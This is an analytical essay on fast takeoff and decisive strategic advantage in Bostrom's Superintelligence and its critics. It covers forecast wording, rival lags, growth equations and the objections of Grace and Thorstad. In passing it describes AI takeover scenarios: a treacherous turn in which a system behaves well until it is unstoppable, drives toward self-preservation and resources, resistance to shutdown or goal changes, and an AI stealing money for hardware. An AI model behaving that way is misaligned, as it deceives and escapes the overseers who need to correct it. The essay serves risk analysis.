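# Fast takeoff and decisive strategic advantage as predictions in the early case for AI risk

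## What do fast takeoff and decisive strategic advantage mean?

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence, a takeoff is the transition from machines about as capable as a person to machines far more capable than all of humanity together. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead, in technology and other things, large enough to let its holder take over the world. The standard definitions of both terms come from *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The early case for AI risk predicted that AI would go from human level to far beyond it very quickly, and that the first project to get there could end up in control of the world.

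These ideas are older than the terms "fast takeoff" and "decisive strategic advantage". In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it would build a still better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Good at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), and added that the explosion would probably happen faster than any earlier technical revolution and might surprise even the researchers who started it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, extended the argument to power, writing that the goals of the first mind able to improve itself may determine the future of all intelligence that originates on Earth.

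### From human level to superintelligence

"Human-level AI" is a rather blurry threshold. In the expert surveys that Bostrom cites, it means a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. To describe the takeoff, he uses a slightly different marker, the human baseline, which is the intellectual capability of a representative adult with access to the information sources and technical aids of a developed country. He fixes this baseline at its 2014 level so that it doesn't move even if people get smarter.

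Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The chess program Deep Fritz does not qualify, because it can only play chess. The definition does not specify how a superintelligence works or whether it is conscious.

A takeoff begins when the best machine reaches the human baseline. The machine then passes the civilization baseline, where it equals the combined intellectual capability of all humanity (as of 2014), and the takeoff ends when it reaches strong superintelligence, which is vastly above that. Along the way there may also be a crossover, after which the system's own work, rather than people's work on it, drives most of its further improvement. The crossover matters because, from then on, a smarter system does better work on itself, which makes it smarter again.

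Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, part of her online reading group on the book, used Google to show how far an ordinary organisation is from crossover. Suppose Google makes its search 10% faster. If its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast as the last. This feedback is too small to notice. If Google also drove its employees to work, planned their meals and organised their thoughts, and made all of this 10% better at once, its staff might become nearly 10% more productive. Google would then be at crossover, with most of its inputs coming from its own products. Grace found that hard to imagine for Google and harder for most other projects.

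Bostrom distinguishes how long a takeoff lasts from when it starts. Someone can think human-level AI is a century away and still expect the transition from there to superintelligence to take a few days.

He distinguishes three speeds of takeoff, and the faster the takeoff, the less people can do about it. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough to train new experts, try several approaches and negotiate treaties. In a moderate takeoff, which lasts months or years, existing institutions can react, but there is no time to build new ones. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days and could be over before anyone notices, so the outcome depends on the preparations people had already made.

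The boundaries of this scale are imprecise. The definitions don't cover takeoffs that last weeks. A chapter later, Bostrom counts weeks as fast and "many years" as slow, which arguably makes an eight-year takeoff slow, though it is moderate under the original definitions. Anyone who wants to score the prediction has to choose a reading first. Later writers have also used the terms differently. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), co-written by the philosopher Will MacAskill, is about AI driving a century of technological progress in a few years. That would be extremely fast by historical standards but moderate on Bostrom's scale.

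### World domination and singletons

The holder of a decisive strategic advantage might not use it. If the holder does use it to shut out all rivals, the result is a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The term is neutral and would apply to a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everybody follows and enforces on everybody else. Some of these could come about by agreement, without anyone ever having had the power to conquer others.

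According to the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, the size of the lead needed depends on the surroundings. A technology that would have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also notes that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, since the winner may have to be safe from every present and future attack.

Readers of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a later instalment of the same reading group, debated whether the American atomic monopoly after 1945 met the definition. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities immediately and building more bombs while the Soviet Union was in disarray. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would probably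 not have defeated it. Alternate history can't settle the question, but the definition sets a high bar if even a monopoly on the most destructive weapon ever built is a debatable case.

### The argument as a chain

The early argument has five links:

1. People build human-level AI, and a takeoff follows.
2. The takeoff is fast.
3. One project, or the system it has built, gets so far ahead that it holds a decisive strategic advantage.
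4. The system's goals conflict with human ones.
5. Nobody can correct the mistake.

A fast takeoff matters mainly because it can give one project a decisive lead. If the takeoff lasts days and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader finishes before the rival's takeoff begins. That lead makes a mistake in the system's goals permanent, because a system that can dominate the world can also stop people from switching it off or giving it new goals. This is why Bostrom writes in his preface that humanity looks likely to get only one chance.

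Bostrom argues that a system's good behaviour while it is weak is poor evidence of how it will behave later, so early testing may not reveal bad goals. A weak system with bad goals has reason to behave well, because good behaviour gets it released, and it has no reason to stop until human opposition no longer matters. He calls the change in behaviour at that point the treacherous turn.

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map on the website of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reconstructs the argument without a separate premise about speed. Its case for a takeover rests on three premises: the system can take control of all resources on Earth, its goals could be almost anything, and almost any goal gives it reason to gather resources. The map includes feedback between AI and AI development elsewhere, as a reason to think superintelligence is a serious possibility this century.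 In the book, however, Bostrom opens his chapter on decisive advantage with takeoff speed, which he treats as a key parameter for the size of the lead.

### Possibility claims and forecasts

MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) lists the intelligence explosion alongside claims about what goals an AI could have, and presents them all as theses about "purely factual questions". The questions are all factual, but they are of different kinds, and different evidence bears on them.

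The orthogonality thesis, in Bostrom's version, is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be, where "intelligence" means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, gives the example of an agent as clever as Einstein whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass in a yard. Such an agent would be odd, but the idea of it is not contradictory.

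This is a possibility claim. LessWrong's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page on a discussion site where much of this debate took place, spells it out as a statement that at least one such agent exists somewhere in the space of possible designs. The argument goes by way of a bribe. If rich aliens offered people a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips. The reasoning is the same whether one wants the money or the paperclips, so an agent that simply wants paperclips could reason just as well. (Goals that nobody could pursue at any price, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even, fall outside the claim.)

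Some philosophers think that any mind that knows what is right must be motivated to do it, which would make the thesis false. The same page reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives some weight to the possibility that only certain goals can stay stable in powerful real-world systems that reflect on themselves. That would be bad news, since human-friendly goals might be among the unstable ones.

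Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, it does not establish the fourth link of the chain, because it implies only that an AI could have a goal like making paperclips, not that the first superintelligence will. Bostrom therefore adds that a simple goal, such as computing the digits of pi, is easier to write down and easier for a machine to learn than human flourishing, so a programmer in a hurry will tend to choose it. MIRI's list includes a related thesis, that human values take a very long description and a goal picked at random would almost certainly miss them. Both are claims about what is likely, and both could be wrong even if the orthogonality thesis is true.

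According to the instrumental convergence thesis, certain intermediate aims will help an intelligent agent with a final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations. Bostrom lists preserving itself, keeping its present goals, getting smarter, improving its technology, and acquiring more resources. A machine with no ill will towards people could therefore still endanger them, because they are made of useful matter, depend on more of it, and might interfere.

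Bostrom gives many exceptions to this tendency. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence. An agent that needs partners may change its goals so that others can trust it. More important for the chain of argument, an agent that faces competitors of similar power, or that lacks the technology to exploit new resources easily, may find that acquiring more is not worthwhile. He expects the drive for intelligence and resources to be strongest in an agent that has no serious rivals or is about to far surpass them. The strength of the convergence premise therefore depends partly on the prediction about decisive advantage.

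Fast takeoff and decisive strategic advantage are forecasts, which means they are claims about what will happen and can be given a probability. A usable forecast needs an event, the condition under which it applies, a time span, a probability and a way to tell afterwards whether it came true. Few of the early statements had all five.

Good came close to making a testable prediction in 1965, when he wrote that it was "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. By 2001, it was clear that they had not. Vinge gave dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. In 2005, Bostrom gave his own opinion that intelligent life from Earth will probably form a singleton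 "eventually". This includes an event and a rough probability, but no date by which it could be shown wrong.

A survey question in *Superintelligence* asked AI experts to assume that human-level machine intelligence exists and to say how soon superintelligence would follow. In the combined sample, the probability was 10% for within two years and 75% for within thirty. These are conditional forecasts with a clear condition, event, time span and probability, but the experts had no agreed way to recognise either end of the interval. Some of the researchers whose interviews Bostrom cites thought the idea of a human level was ill-defined. A machine can be far better than people at one task and worse at another, which makes it unclear when to start timing the takeoff.

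Both of the early forecasts have the same condition, that human-level AI arrives at all. If it never does, they are void, which is a different thing from being wrong. The forecast about decisive advantage also leans on the one about speed, so nobody can estimate the two separately and simply multiply. The probability of catastrophe by this route is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(route) = P(H) × P(F given H) × P(D given H and F) × P(G given H, F and D) × P(N given H, F, D and G)

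Here H stands for a takeoff from human-level AI, F for that takeoff being fast, D for one project or system gaining a decisive advantage, G for goals that conflict with human ones, and N for nobody being able to correct them. For illustration, if every factor is 80%, the product is about 33%, and if every factor is 50%, it is about 3%. The product covers only this route, and a slower takeoff might still go wrong in a different way. Orthogonality has no factor of its own. G could have any value if orthogonality is true, but would fall to nearly zero if it were false because every sufficiently clever mind came to share human values.

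## What did Superintelligence predict in 2014, and how firmly?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom forecasts the speed of a takeoff in chapter 4 and the chances of a decisive strategic advantage in chapter 5. He gives no numerical probability for either. He writes "likely", "improbable" or "cannot be excluded", so readers have to judge from those words how firm his predictions are. Page numbers refer to the first edition.

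In the preface (p. viii), Bostrom apologises for an "unsightly smudge" of hedging words but says he placed each one carefully and deliberately. He also thinks that many of his points are probably wrong and that the book is likely to be seriously misleading. He still prefers it to the alternatives, including the default view that people can ignore superintelligence for now.

| Forecast | Bostrom's wording | Page | Firmness |
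|---|---|---|---|
| A big breakthrough in AI comes this century | "somewhat likely" | vii | Weak |
| A takeoff, if there is one, is explosive | "likely" | 65 | Moderate |
| Reaching village-idiot level takes longer than going from there to far above any human | "almost certainly" | 70 | Strong |
| The takeoff is fast or medium, rather than slow | "looks more likely" | 77 | Moderate to weak |
| Two projects go through a fast takeoff at once | "highly unlikely" | 82 | Strong |
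| Two projects go through a medium takeoff at once | "could easily go either way" | 82 | None |
| Several projects go through a slow takeoff in parallel | "highly likely" | 82 | Strong |
| Governments try to nationalise a project they think is close to takeoff | "likely" | 84 | Moderate |
| Whoever controls the first superintelligence has a decisive advantage | "probably", later "might well" | 95, 115 | Moderate, later weak |

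The gradings in the last column are judgements about the wording. Bostrom is mostly firmest in his conditional forecasts. For example, he is confident about what would follow from a fast takeoff, but much less confident that one will happen.

### The forecast about speed

*Superintelligence* does not include a date for human-level AI in its forecast. Bostrom says on page vii that his argument does not depend on a breakthrough being near or on anyone being able to predict its date precisely.

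On page 65, Bostrom concedes a serious objection, that the base rate for a fast or medium takeoff (how often one has happened before) is zero. The nearest precedents for a change this large are the Agricultural Revolution, which took centuries to millennia, and the Industrial Revolution, which took decades to centuries. In a note, he mentions a widely recognised way the existing world order could end within hours, a global nuclear war, but that hasn't happened either. He still says that a slow takeoff is improbable and that a takeoff, if one occurs, "will likely be explosive".

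Twelve pages later, on page 77, he is more cautious. After discussing how hard a human-level system would be to improve and how much effort would go into improving it, he concludes that a fast or medium takeoff "looks more likely" but that he cannot exclude a slow one. One reason for doubt is that nobody knew how hard it would be to improve such a system's software. Another is that the first such system might come from a large project running on expensive supercomputers, at a time when computing had stopped getting steadily cheaper, and that project could not easily buy a thousand times more hardware. This hedge is useful because readers can see which facts would make a slow takeoff more probable.

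The two statements also differ in content. Bostrom never defines "explosive" in days or months, whereas "fast or medium" covers everything from minutes to years. If AI took four years to get from human level to superintelligence, page 77 would be right, but a reader who had stopped at page 65 might have expected a faster transition.

Bostrom's most confident statement about speed is in a picture caption on page 70. He writes that building a machine about as smart as a village idiot will almost certainly be harder and take longer than improving that machine until it is much smarter than any human. But many slow takeoffs would also fit this forecast. Suppose AI research started in 1950 and a machine reached village-idiot level in 2030. The first step would have taken 80 years, so the second could take 70 and the forecast would still be correct.

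Two other remarks put rough limits on Bostrom's probabilities, and the book gives nothing more precise. He calls a slow takeoff "improbable", so he presumably gives it less than 50%. On page 20 he says he finds a relatively quick arrival of superintelligence more probable than the experts in his survey did. They put 10% on it arriving within two years of human-level AI, which suggests that he gives a takeoff that fast more than 10%.

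### Historical lags between rivals

In chapter 5, Bostrom asks how many projects would go through a takeoff at the same time. The answer depends on how long a takeoff lasts compared with the gap between rivals. Takeoffs lasting decades would overlap even if rivals were a few years apart.

To estimate the gap, he looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important.

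| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
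| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Bostrom concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. All six cases fit his forecasts for the two extremes, because the shortest lag, one month, is longer than a takeoff of days, and the longest, five years, is shorter than a takeoff of decades. For a takeoff of twelve months, three of the lags are too short to keep the projects' takeoffs from overlapping and three are long enough, which fits his forecast that a takeoff of intermediate length could go either way. The average lag is about 26 months, but none of the six is close to it.

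Six cases, however, are too few to establish "highly unlikely" by count alone. If the true chance of a lag short enough for two fast takeoffs to overlap were 39%, six independent races would still all avoid such a lag about 5% of the time (0.61 to the sixth power). The length of the lags is stronger evidence, since even the shortest would have to shrink tenfold to fit inside a three-day takeoff.

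The six races were not independent, since the same two governments ran all of them within thirty years and four of the six depended on rockets. The laggard often had help from espionage and published information. All six also needed heavy physical equipment, and Bostrom suggests that mathematical inventions may be a closer comparison to AI. British government cryptographers knew two of the central ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, before academics discovered them in 1976 and 1978. Large software projects might be a closer comparison still, but developers release software in instalments and competing programs do different things, so he finds it hard to measure how far one project lags another.

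Even for bombs, the lag depends on what counts as catching up. Bostrom's table dates the Soviet fusion bomb to 1953, when the Soviet Union first tested a bomb with fusion reactions. But his 36-month lag runs to 1955, when it tested one that got most of its power from fusion. If measured to 1953, the lag would be less than a year. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that such gaps are often somewhat arbitrary.

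Lags have also shrunk over the centuries. China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years, and Europeans mastered porcelain only in the eighteenth century, over a thousand years after the Chinese. Bostrom thinks that globalisation and surveillance may shorten lags further but won't eliminate them, because some teams will have better people or better luck. Even a rival who can monitor the leader closely may need many months to switch to the leader's approach. He adds in a note that the gap between first and second place tends to shrink as more projects compete, though he expects only a handful of serious contenders.

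A more basic problem is that the lags measure how long the leader stayed ahead, not how much power the lead gave it. None of these leads ended in world domination, even though Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or at least could have built one, during its 49 months as the only nuclear power. The table therefore supports the forecasts about overlapping takeoffs much better than it supports the forecast about power.

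### A decisive lead without a fast takeoff

On pages 82 and 83, Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts twelve months and reaches crossover, the point at which the system starts to do most of the work of improving itself, at month nine. The leading project is six months ahead of the next one. The leader reaches strong superintelligence at month twelve, and the follower, which started at month six, reaches crossover three months later, at month fifteen. Bostrom concludes that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage and could use it to disable its competitors, even though the two takeoffs overlap and neither counts as fast.

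The arithmetic generalises. Let T be the length of the takeoff, C the time from its start to crossover, and L the lead, all in months. The leader finishes at T and the follower reaches crossover at L + C, so the leader's margin is

M = L + C − T

In the example this is 6 + 9 − 12 = 3. The margin is positive whenever L is greater than T − C, that is, whenever the lead is longer than the final stretch from crossover to strong superintelligence. The length of the whole takeoff doesn't matter. If a takeoff lasted ten years and crossover came three months before the end, a leader with a six-month lead would have the same three-month margin. With a final stretch of three months, five of the six Cold War lags would have been long enough, the exception being the one-month gap in human spaceflight.

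Bostrom compares the projects to two cyclists climbing a steep hill. Once the first is speeding down the other side, the distance between them grows, even if they are still the same number of minutes apart.

The example assumes that the follower stays exactly six months behind, which is questionable. Katja Grace pointed out that most improvement before crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the leader during that period. So for the first nine months, the follower may have access to much of what is driving the leader's progress.

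The follower might also catch up by copying or stealing the leader's work, though Bostrom gives reasons why this could be harder than usual. An AI has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe, and a project that has fallen too far behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries even if it learns about them. But he warns in a note that an early self-improving AI could be especially easy to steal, since a thief could carry it out on a portable memory device.

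The example also assumes that a few months as the only superintelligence are enough to take control. In the discussion on Grace's page, Paul Christiano argued that if a project with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times as productive, it would produce only a modest fraction of the world's output. At 1,000 times, it would be smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but short of that he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Bostrom himself claims only that his example is "a serious possibility" that raises the leader's chances.

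Governments might also interfere. Bostrom expects them to try to nationalise any project they think is close to a takeoff, and thinks a powerful state might steal or destroy a foreign one. But they would have to notice that a takeoff was close, and he thinks intelligence agencies could miss it completely, particularly if the breakthrough came soon, before the subject had become prominent. To get the Manhattan Project started, Leo Szilard had to persuade Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt.

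Bostrom also leaves open the size of the winning project. It might take a very large research programme or a small group, and he does not rule out a lone hacker. No outcome could contradict this, so it is hardly a forecast.

The last question is whether the winner would use its advantage to form a singleton. Bostrom lists several things that hold human organisations back from doing so. Each extra unit of resources benefits them less, they follow rules that forbid some actions whatever the benefit, they are unsure what would happen next, and conquest takes a lot of resources. Their members also have to worry about being excluded by one another. Suppose sixty members of a group of a hundred could seize power and exclude the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five could exclude the last fifteen, so each of the original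 hundred has a reason to leave the existing rules alone.

A single AI has no factions, and it might not share the other restraints. A large enough technological lead could also make a takeover easy. Bostrom concludes that a power with superintelligence would be more likely to use its advantage, but he doesn't say how likely.

### Putting numbers on the words

The forecasts about speed and advantage combine by the ordinary rule for averaging over cases:

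P(advantage) = P(fast) × P(advantage given fast) + P(moderate) × P(advantage given moderate) + P(slow) × P(advantage given slow)

The numbers in the table below are illustrative, not Bostrom's. The second column is one way to translate "highly unlikely", "either way" and "highly likely" from page 82 into numbers. The faster view is roughly what a reader might take from page 77. The slower view is that of someone who expects takeoff to last decades.

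| Takeoff | P(advantage given speed) | Weight, faster view | Contribution | Weight, slower view | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.285 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| Moderate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| Slow | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| Total | | 1.00 | about 0.56 | 1.00 | about 0.28 |

Moving from the faster view to the slower one halves the probability of a decisive advantage. But 28% is still high for an outcome in which someone could dominate the world. A person could give fast takeoff only a 5% chance and still have reason to worry about a single winner.

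Under the slower view, the moderate row supplies more than 60% of the total, so the result depends heavily on that row's conditional probability, the only one on which Bostrom doesn't lean either way. If moderate takeoffs usually end in a sprint, as in his example, that probability might be 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the two totals would rise to about 0.71 and 0.39. If rivals copy each other quickly, it might be 0.2, and the totals would fall to about 0.41 and 0.18.

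On page 82 Bostrom discusses whether projects' takeoffs overlap, but the table restates this as whether one project gains a decisive advantage. That works only if a project that goes through its takeoff alone nearly always gains that advantage and one that overlaps with others seldom does. His own two-project example contradicts the second assumption. He recognises the problem and says that what matters is how close the projects are in capability when they finish their takeoffs.

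### Honest uncertainty or loose wording?

Bostrom had good reason to hedge, and he would have deserved less trust if he had given a date and a duration for the intelligence explosion. Nobody in 2014 had seen a human-level AI, and experts who forecast in fields like this one tend to be overconfident. In a note on page 265, Bostrom recommends responding to this overconfidence by spreading probability over a wider range of outcomes.

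But in the same note Bostrom argues that refusing to give explicit probabilities only hides the uncertainty and does not remove it. By that standard, the lack of a number for takeoff speed is a fault in the book. "Likely" could mean 60% or 90%, and readers can't tell which he meant. A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If the takeoff is slow, a 60% forecast of "fast or medium" scores 0.36 and a 90% forecast scores 0.81. If it is fast or medium, the scores are 0.16 and 0.01.

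Early readers disagreed about how much Bostrom had claimed. Brundage called the book "highly tentative and caveated in important respects", and thought this was appropriate so early in the research. He summarised Bostrom's position on page 77 as being that people should take the possibility of a fast or moderate takeoff quite seriously, which is weaker than saying that it looks more likely than a slow one. He thought the book hardly settled the matter. He also quoted the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspected AI might one day hit a wall of growing complexity and thought nobody yet knew enough to offer more than informed guesses.

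A post on the EA Forum, *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018), reads the same chapter in nearly the opposite way. It attributes to Bostrom the view that the takeoff would likely be very rapid, on the order of days or even hours, and calls that view absurd. It objects that a superintelligence would need to run physical experiments, build factories and get permits, and that all of this takes time. These are reasonable objections to a takeoff of days. They have much less force against one that takes several years, which Bostrom's conclusion also allows. (One commenter who largely agreed with the post suggested replacing "absurd" with "highly unlikely".)

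Readers can be partly excused for remembering the days and forgetting the years, because two of Bostrom's other passages are easier to remember than the qualification on page 77. On page 71 he imagines a system that masters the Library of Congress within a few weeks, and on page 74 he says that in some scenarios a system's capability might double in seconds.

Grace's step-by-step reconstruction of the argument in *Superintelligence 6* kept the whole range, concluding that human-level AI will likely become superintelligent "within minutes to years". She had to add several unstated assumptions to reach this conclusion, and even then she didn't think the argument held. A participant in the discussion complained that the chapter was too qualitative to distinguish AI from other technologies, because it didn't indicate how much the effort going into AI would grow or where crossover would be.

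Bostrom's hedges seem sincere, but they make his forecast only partly testable. A takeoff lasting several decades would count against him, because he called it improbable, and one lasting a few days would be a striking success. A three-year takeoff would also fit his conclusion, even though some readers thought he had predicted an overnight explosion.

The vagueness is more of a problem later in the argument. On page 95, Bostrom says the controller of the first superintelligence would "probably" have a decisive advantage. On page 115, where he starts to argue that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome, he says the first superintelligence "might well" get one. If he chose every qualifier deliberately, he became less confident in those twenty pages, and he does not explain why.

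Bostrom's 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is about when people should build superintelligence. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes it as a mathematical case for cautious acceleration, and as a striking change from the precaution of 2014. Someone can change their mind about when to build superintelligence without changing their estimate of how long a takeoff would last, so the new advice neither withdraws the 2014 forecast nor makes it firmer.

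## Why was takeoff expected to be fast, and did the model support it?

Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff starts from an equation in chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to add one more unit of intelligence. The equation is true by definition, so using it to make predictions requires assumptions about how the two quantities will change. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise, first because a human-level machine would attract money and researchers, and later because the machine would work on improving itself. He expected recalcitrance to hold steady or fall.

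He thought recalcitrance depended heavily on the route to greater intelligence. Better diet and public health soon bring diminishing returns, and genetic enhancement has to wait for children to grow up. Organisations are hard to improve too, since enormous effort makes the world only a couple of percent more productive each year. AI software might be much easier to improve, particularly if everything else was ready and only one insight was missing.

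### Two growth curves

In Box 4 (pages 75 to 76), Bostrom works out what the equation implies under two assumptions about recalcitrance. Suppose that the effort the system can put into improving itself is proportional to its intelligence, I.

In the first case, recalcitrance is a constant, k. Then dI/dt = I/k, so growth is exponential, with I = I₀e^(t/k). Each doubling takes the same amount of time, which could be short or long depending on k. If each doubling took ten years, a thousandfold gain would take a century.

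In the second case, recalcitrance falls as the system gets smarter and equals 1/I. Before crossover, people supply a constant effort c, so dI/dt = cI. Bostrom supposes that this doubles the system's intelligence every 18 months, which makes c equal to (ln 2)/18, or about 0.0385 per month. At crossover the system's own effort matches theirs, so I = c. Adding the two efforts together gives

dI/dt = (c + I)I

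Let x be the system's intelligence as a multiple of its level at crossover. The time it takes to reach x is then

t = (1/c) × ln(2x / (1 + x))

Setting x = 2 gives 7.5 months for the next doubling, and x = 1,000 gives 17.97 months (usually quoted as 17.9) for a thousandfold gain. As x grows without limit, the fraction inside the logarithm approaches 2, so t approaches (ln 2)/c, or 18 months, when the curve goes to infinity. The rise from a thousandfold gain to infinity takes the last 19 hours.

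The time from crossover to divergence always equals the system's doubling time before crossover. If the system had been doubling every five years, the divergence would come five years after crossover.

This dramatic result comes mostly from the assumption about recalcitrance. The table keeps Bostrom's assumption about effort and changes only the recalcitrance. In every row, human effort alone is improving the system at the same percentage rate at crossover.

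| Recalcitrance as I grows | Next doubling | Thousandfold gain | Goes to infinity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | 7.5 months | 18 months | Yes, at 18 months |
| Falls as 1/√I | 8.8 months | 39 months | Yes, at 41 months |
| Constant | 10.5 months | 13 years | No |
| Rises in proportion to I | 15.4 months | about 2,150 years | No |

The first doubling takes between 7 and 16 months in all four cases, but the time to a thousandfold gain ranges from a year and a half to two thousand years. Someone watching an AI project just after crossover would therefore have trouble telling which case it was in.

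### Grace's ten steps

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* sets out the chapter's argument as follows:

1. Growth in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance.
2. Recalcitrance will probably fall or hold steady when AI reaches human level.
3. Effort on AI research will increase after that.
4. The ratio of effort to recalcitrance will stay similarly high until crossover.
5. A high ratio before crossover will produce explosive growth, or else crossover is close.
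6. So human-level AI will reach crossover within minutes to years.
7. After crossover, effort will climb ever faster as the system's own abilities grow.
8. Recalcitrance will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence.
9. So the system will go from crossover to superintelligence within minutes to years.
10. So human-level AI will likely become superintelligent within minutes to years.

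The assumptions Grace had to add seem to be steps 4, 5 and 8, for which she gives no page references. She thinks step 5 is the most controversial, and both its halves are open to question.

The first half is the claim that a lot of effort on an easy enough problem produces explosive growth. But many technologies attract a surge of effort without growing explosively. Grace looked at renewable energy, which she chose before she knew what the data would show. Government funding in developed countries rose steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis, yet the measures of progress she found were surprisingly weakly related to funding, and some were almost straight lines. This is only one technology, but it is a reason not to assume that more money brings proportionally faster progress.

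The second half is the claim that crossover is near, meaning that one project will soon supply most of its own inputs. Robin Hanson was the best-known critic of this idea. Grace also cites the writer Kevin Kelly, who argued that faster thinking would soon be held up by slower processes. The claim looks stronger now than it did in 2014. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them.

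Step 8 is weaker than it looks. Even if recalcitrance stays constant, a thousandfold gain takes 13 years in the table above, which is hard to fit within "minutes to years". An 18-month doubling time can produce a takeoff of months only if recalcitrance falls.

### Were there overhangs left to use?

Recalcitrance could fall suddenly if there is an overhang, a stock of unused hardware, data or algorithms that a new system could exploit at once. Bostrom's examples include a machine that reaches human level and then reads everything people have written, and a project that buys far more hardware once its program works.

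Grace objected that a project would probably use up these resources on its way to human level. A machine that can read very fast would presumably have read most of the internet while it was still stupid, and if hardware is cheap and helpful, the project would presumably already be using a lot of it.

One participant replied that machines below human level might not be able to read at all, so the ability to use a library could arrive suddenly, but admitted that this suddenness would itself need explaining. Another possibility was that a human-level machine could earn or steal money to buy more hardware. That would help nine people in a basement much more than a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which would already have the money.

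The development of language models mostly supports Grace's view about data. Developers trained models on a large part of the public internet while the models still failed at arithmetic a schoolchild could do. By the time models could do expert work, developers had used most of that data. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress.

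Hardware is more complicated. Developers didn't leave cheap chips idle while they waited for a clever program, but once a model can do an expert's work, the same chips can run many copies of it. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly one researcher's working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would match the daily work of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for error, compared with the thousands of people frontier companies employ.

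This is a big overhang, but it need not come into use all at once. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems take about as much computing power to run as today's, and the chips are also needed to serve customers. If models learn to do research one task at a time, the extra labour will also arrive gradually.

### Thorstad's objections

The most detailed philosophical attack on the growth argument is Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes that self-improving AI will then go through sustained, accelerating growth until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

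He first argues that it is very unusual to claim that growth will stay hyperbolic, approaching infinity at a fixed date, and that such a claim needs unusually good evidence. A 1960 model of world population fitted the data well and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

*Rebooting the Singularity*, an online summary of a paper co-written by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, replies by splitting the hypothesis into a strong and a weak version. The summary argues that the weak version, which gives up a good deal of the original forecast, is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but that self-improvement could still change AI in ways that matter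 for safety within a short time.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. He adds that using AI researchers wouldn't help, because the problems themselves are harder, whoever works on them.

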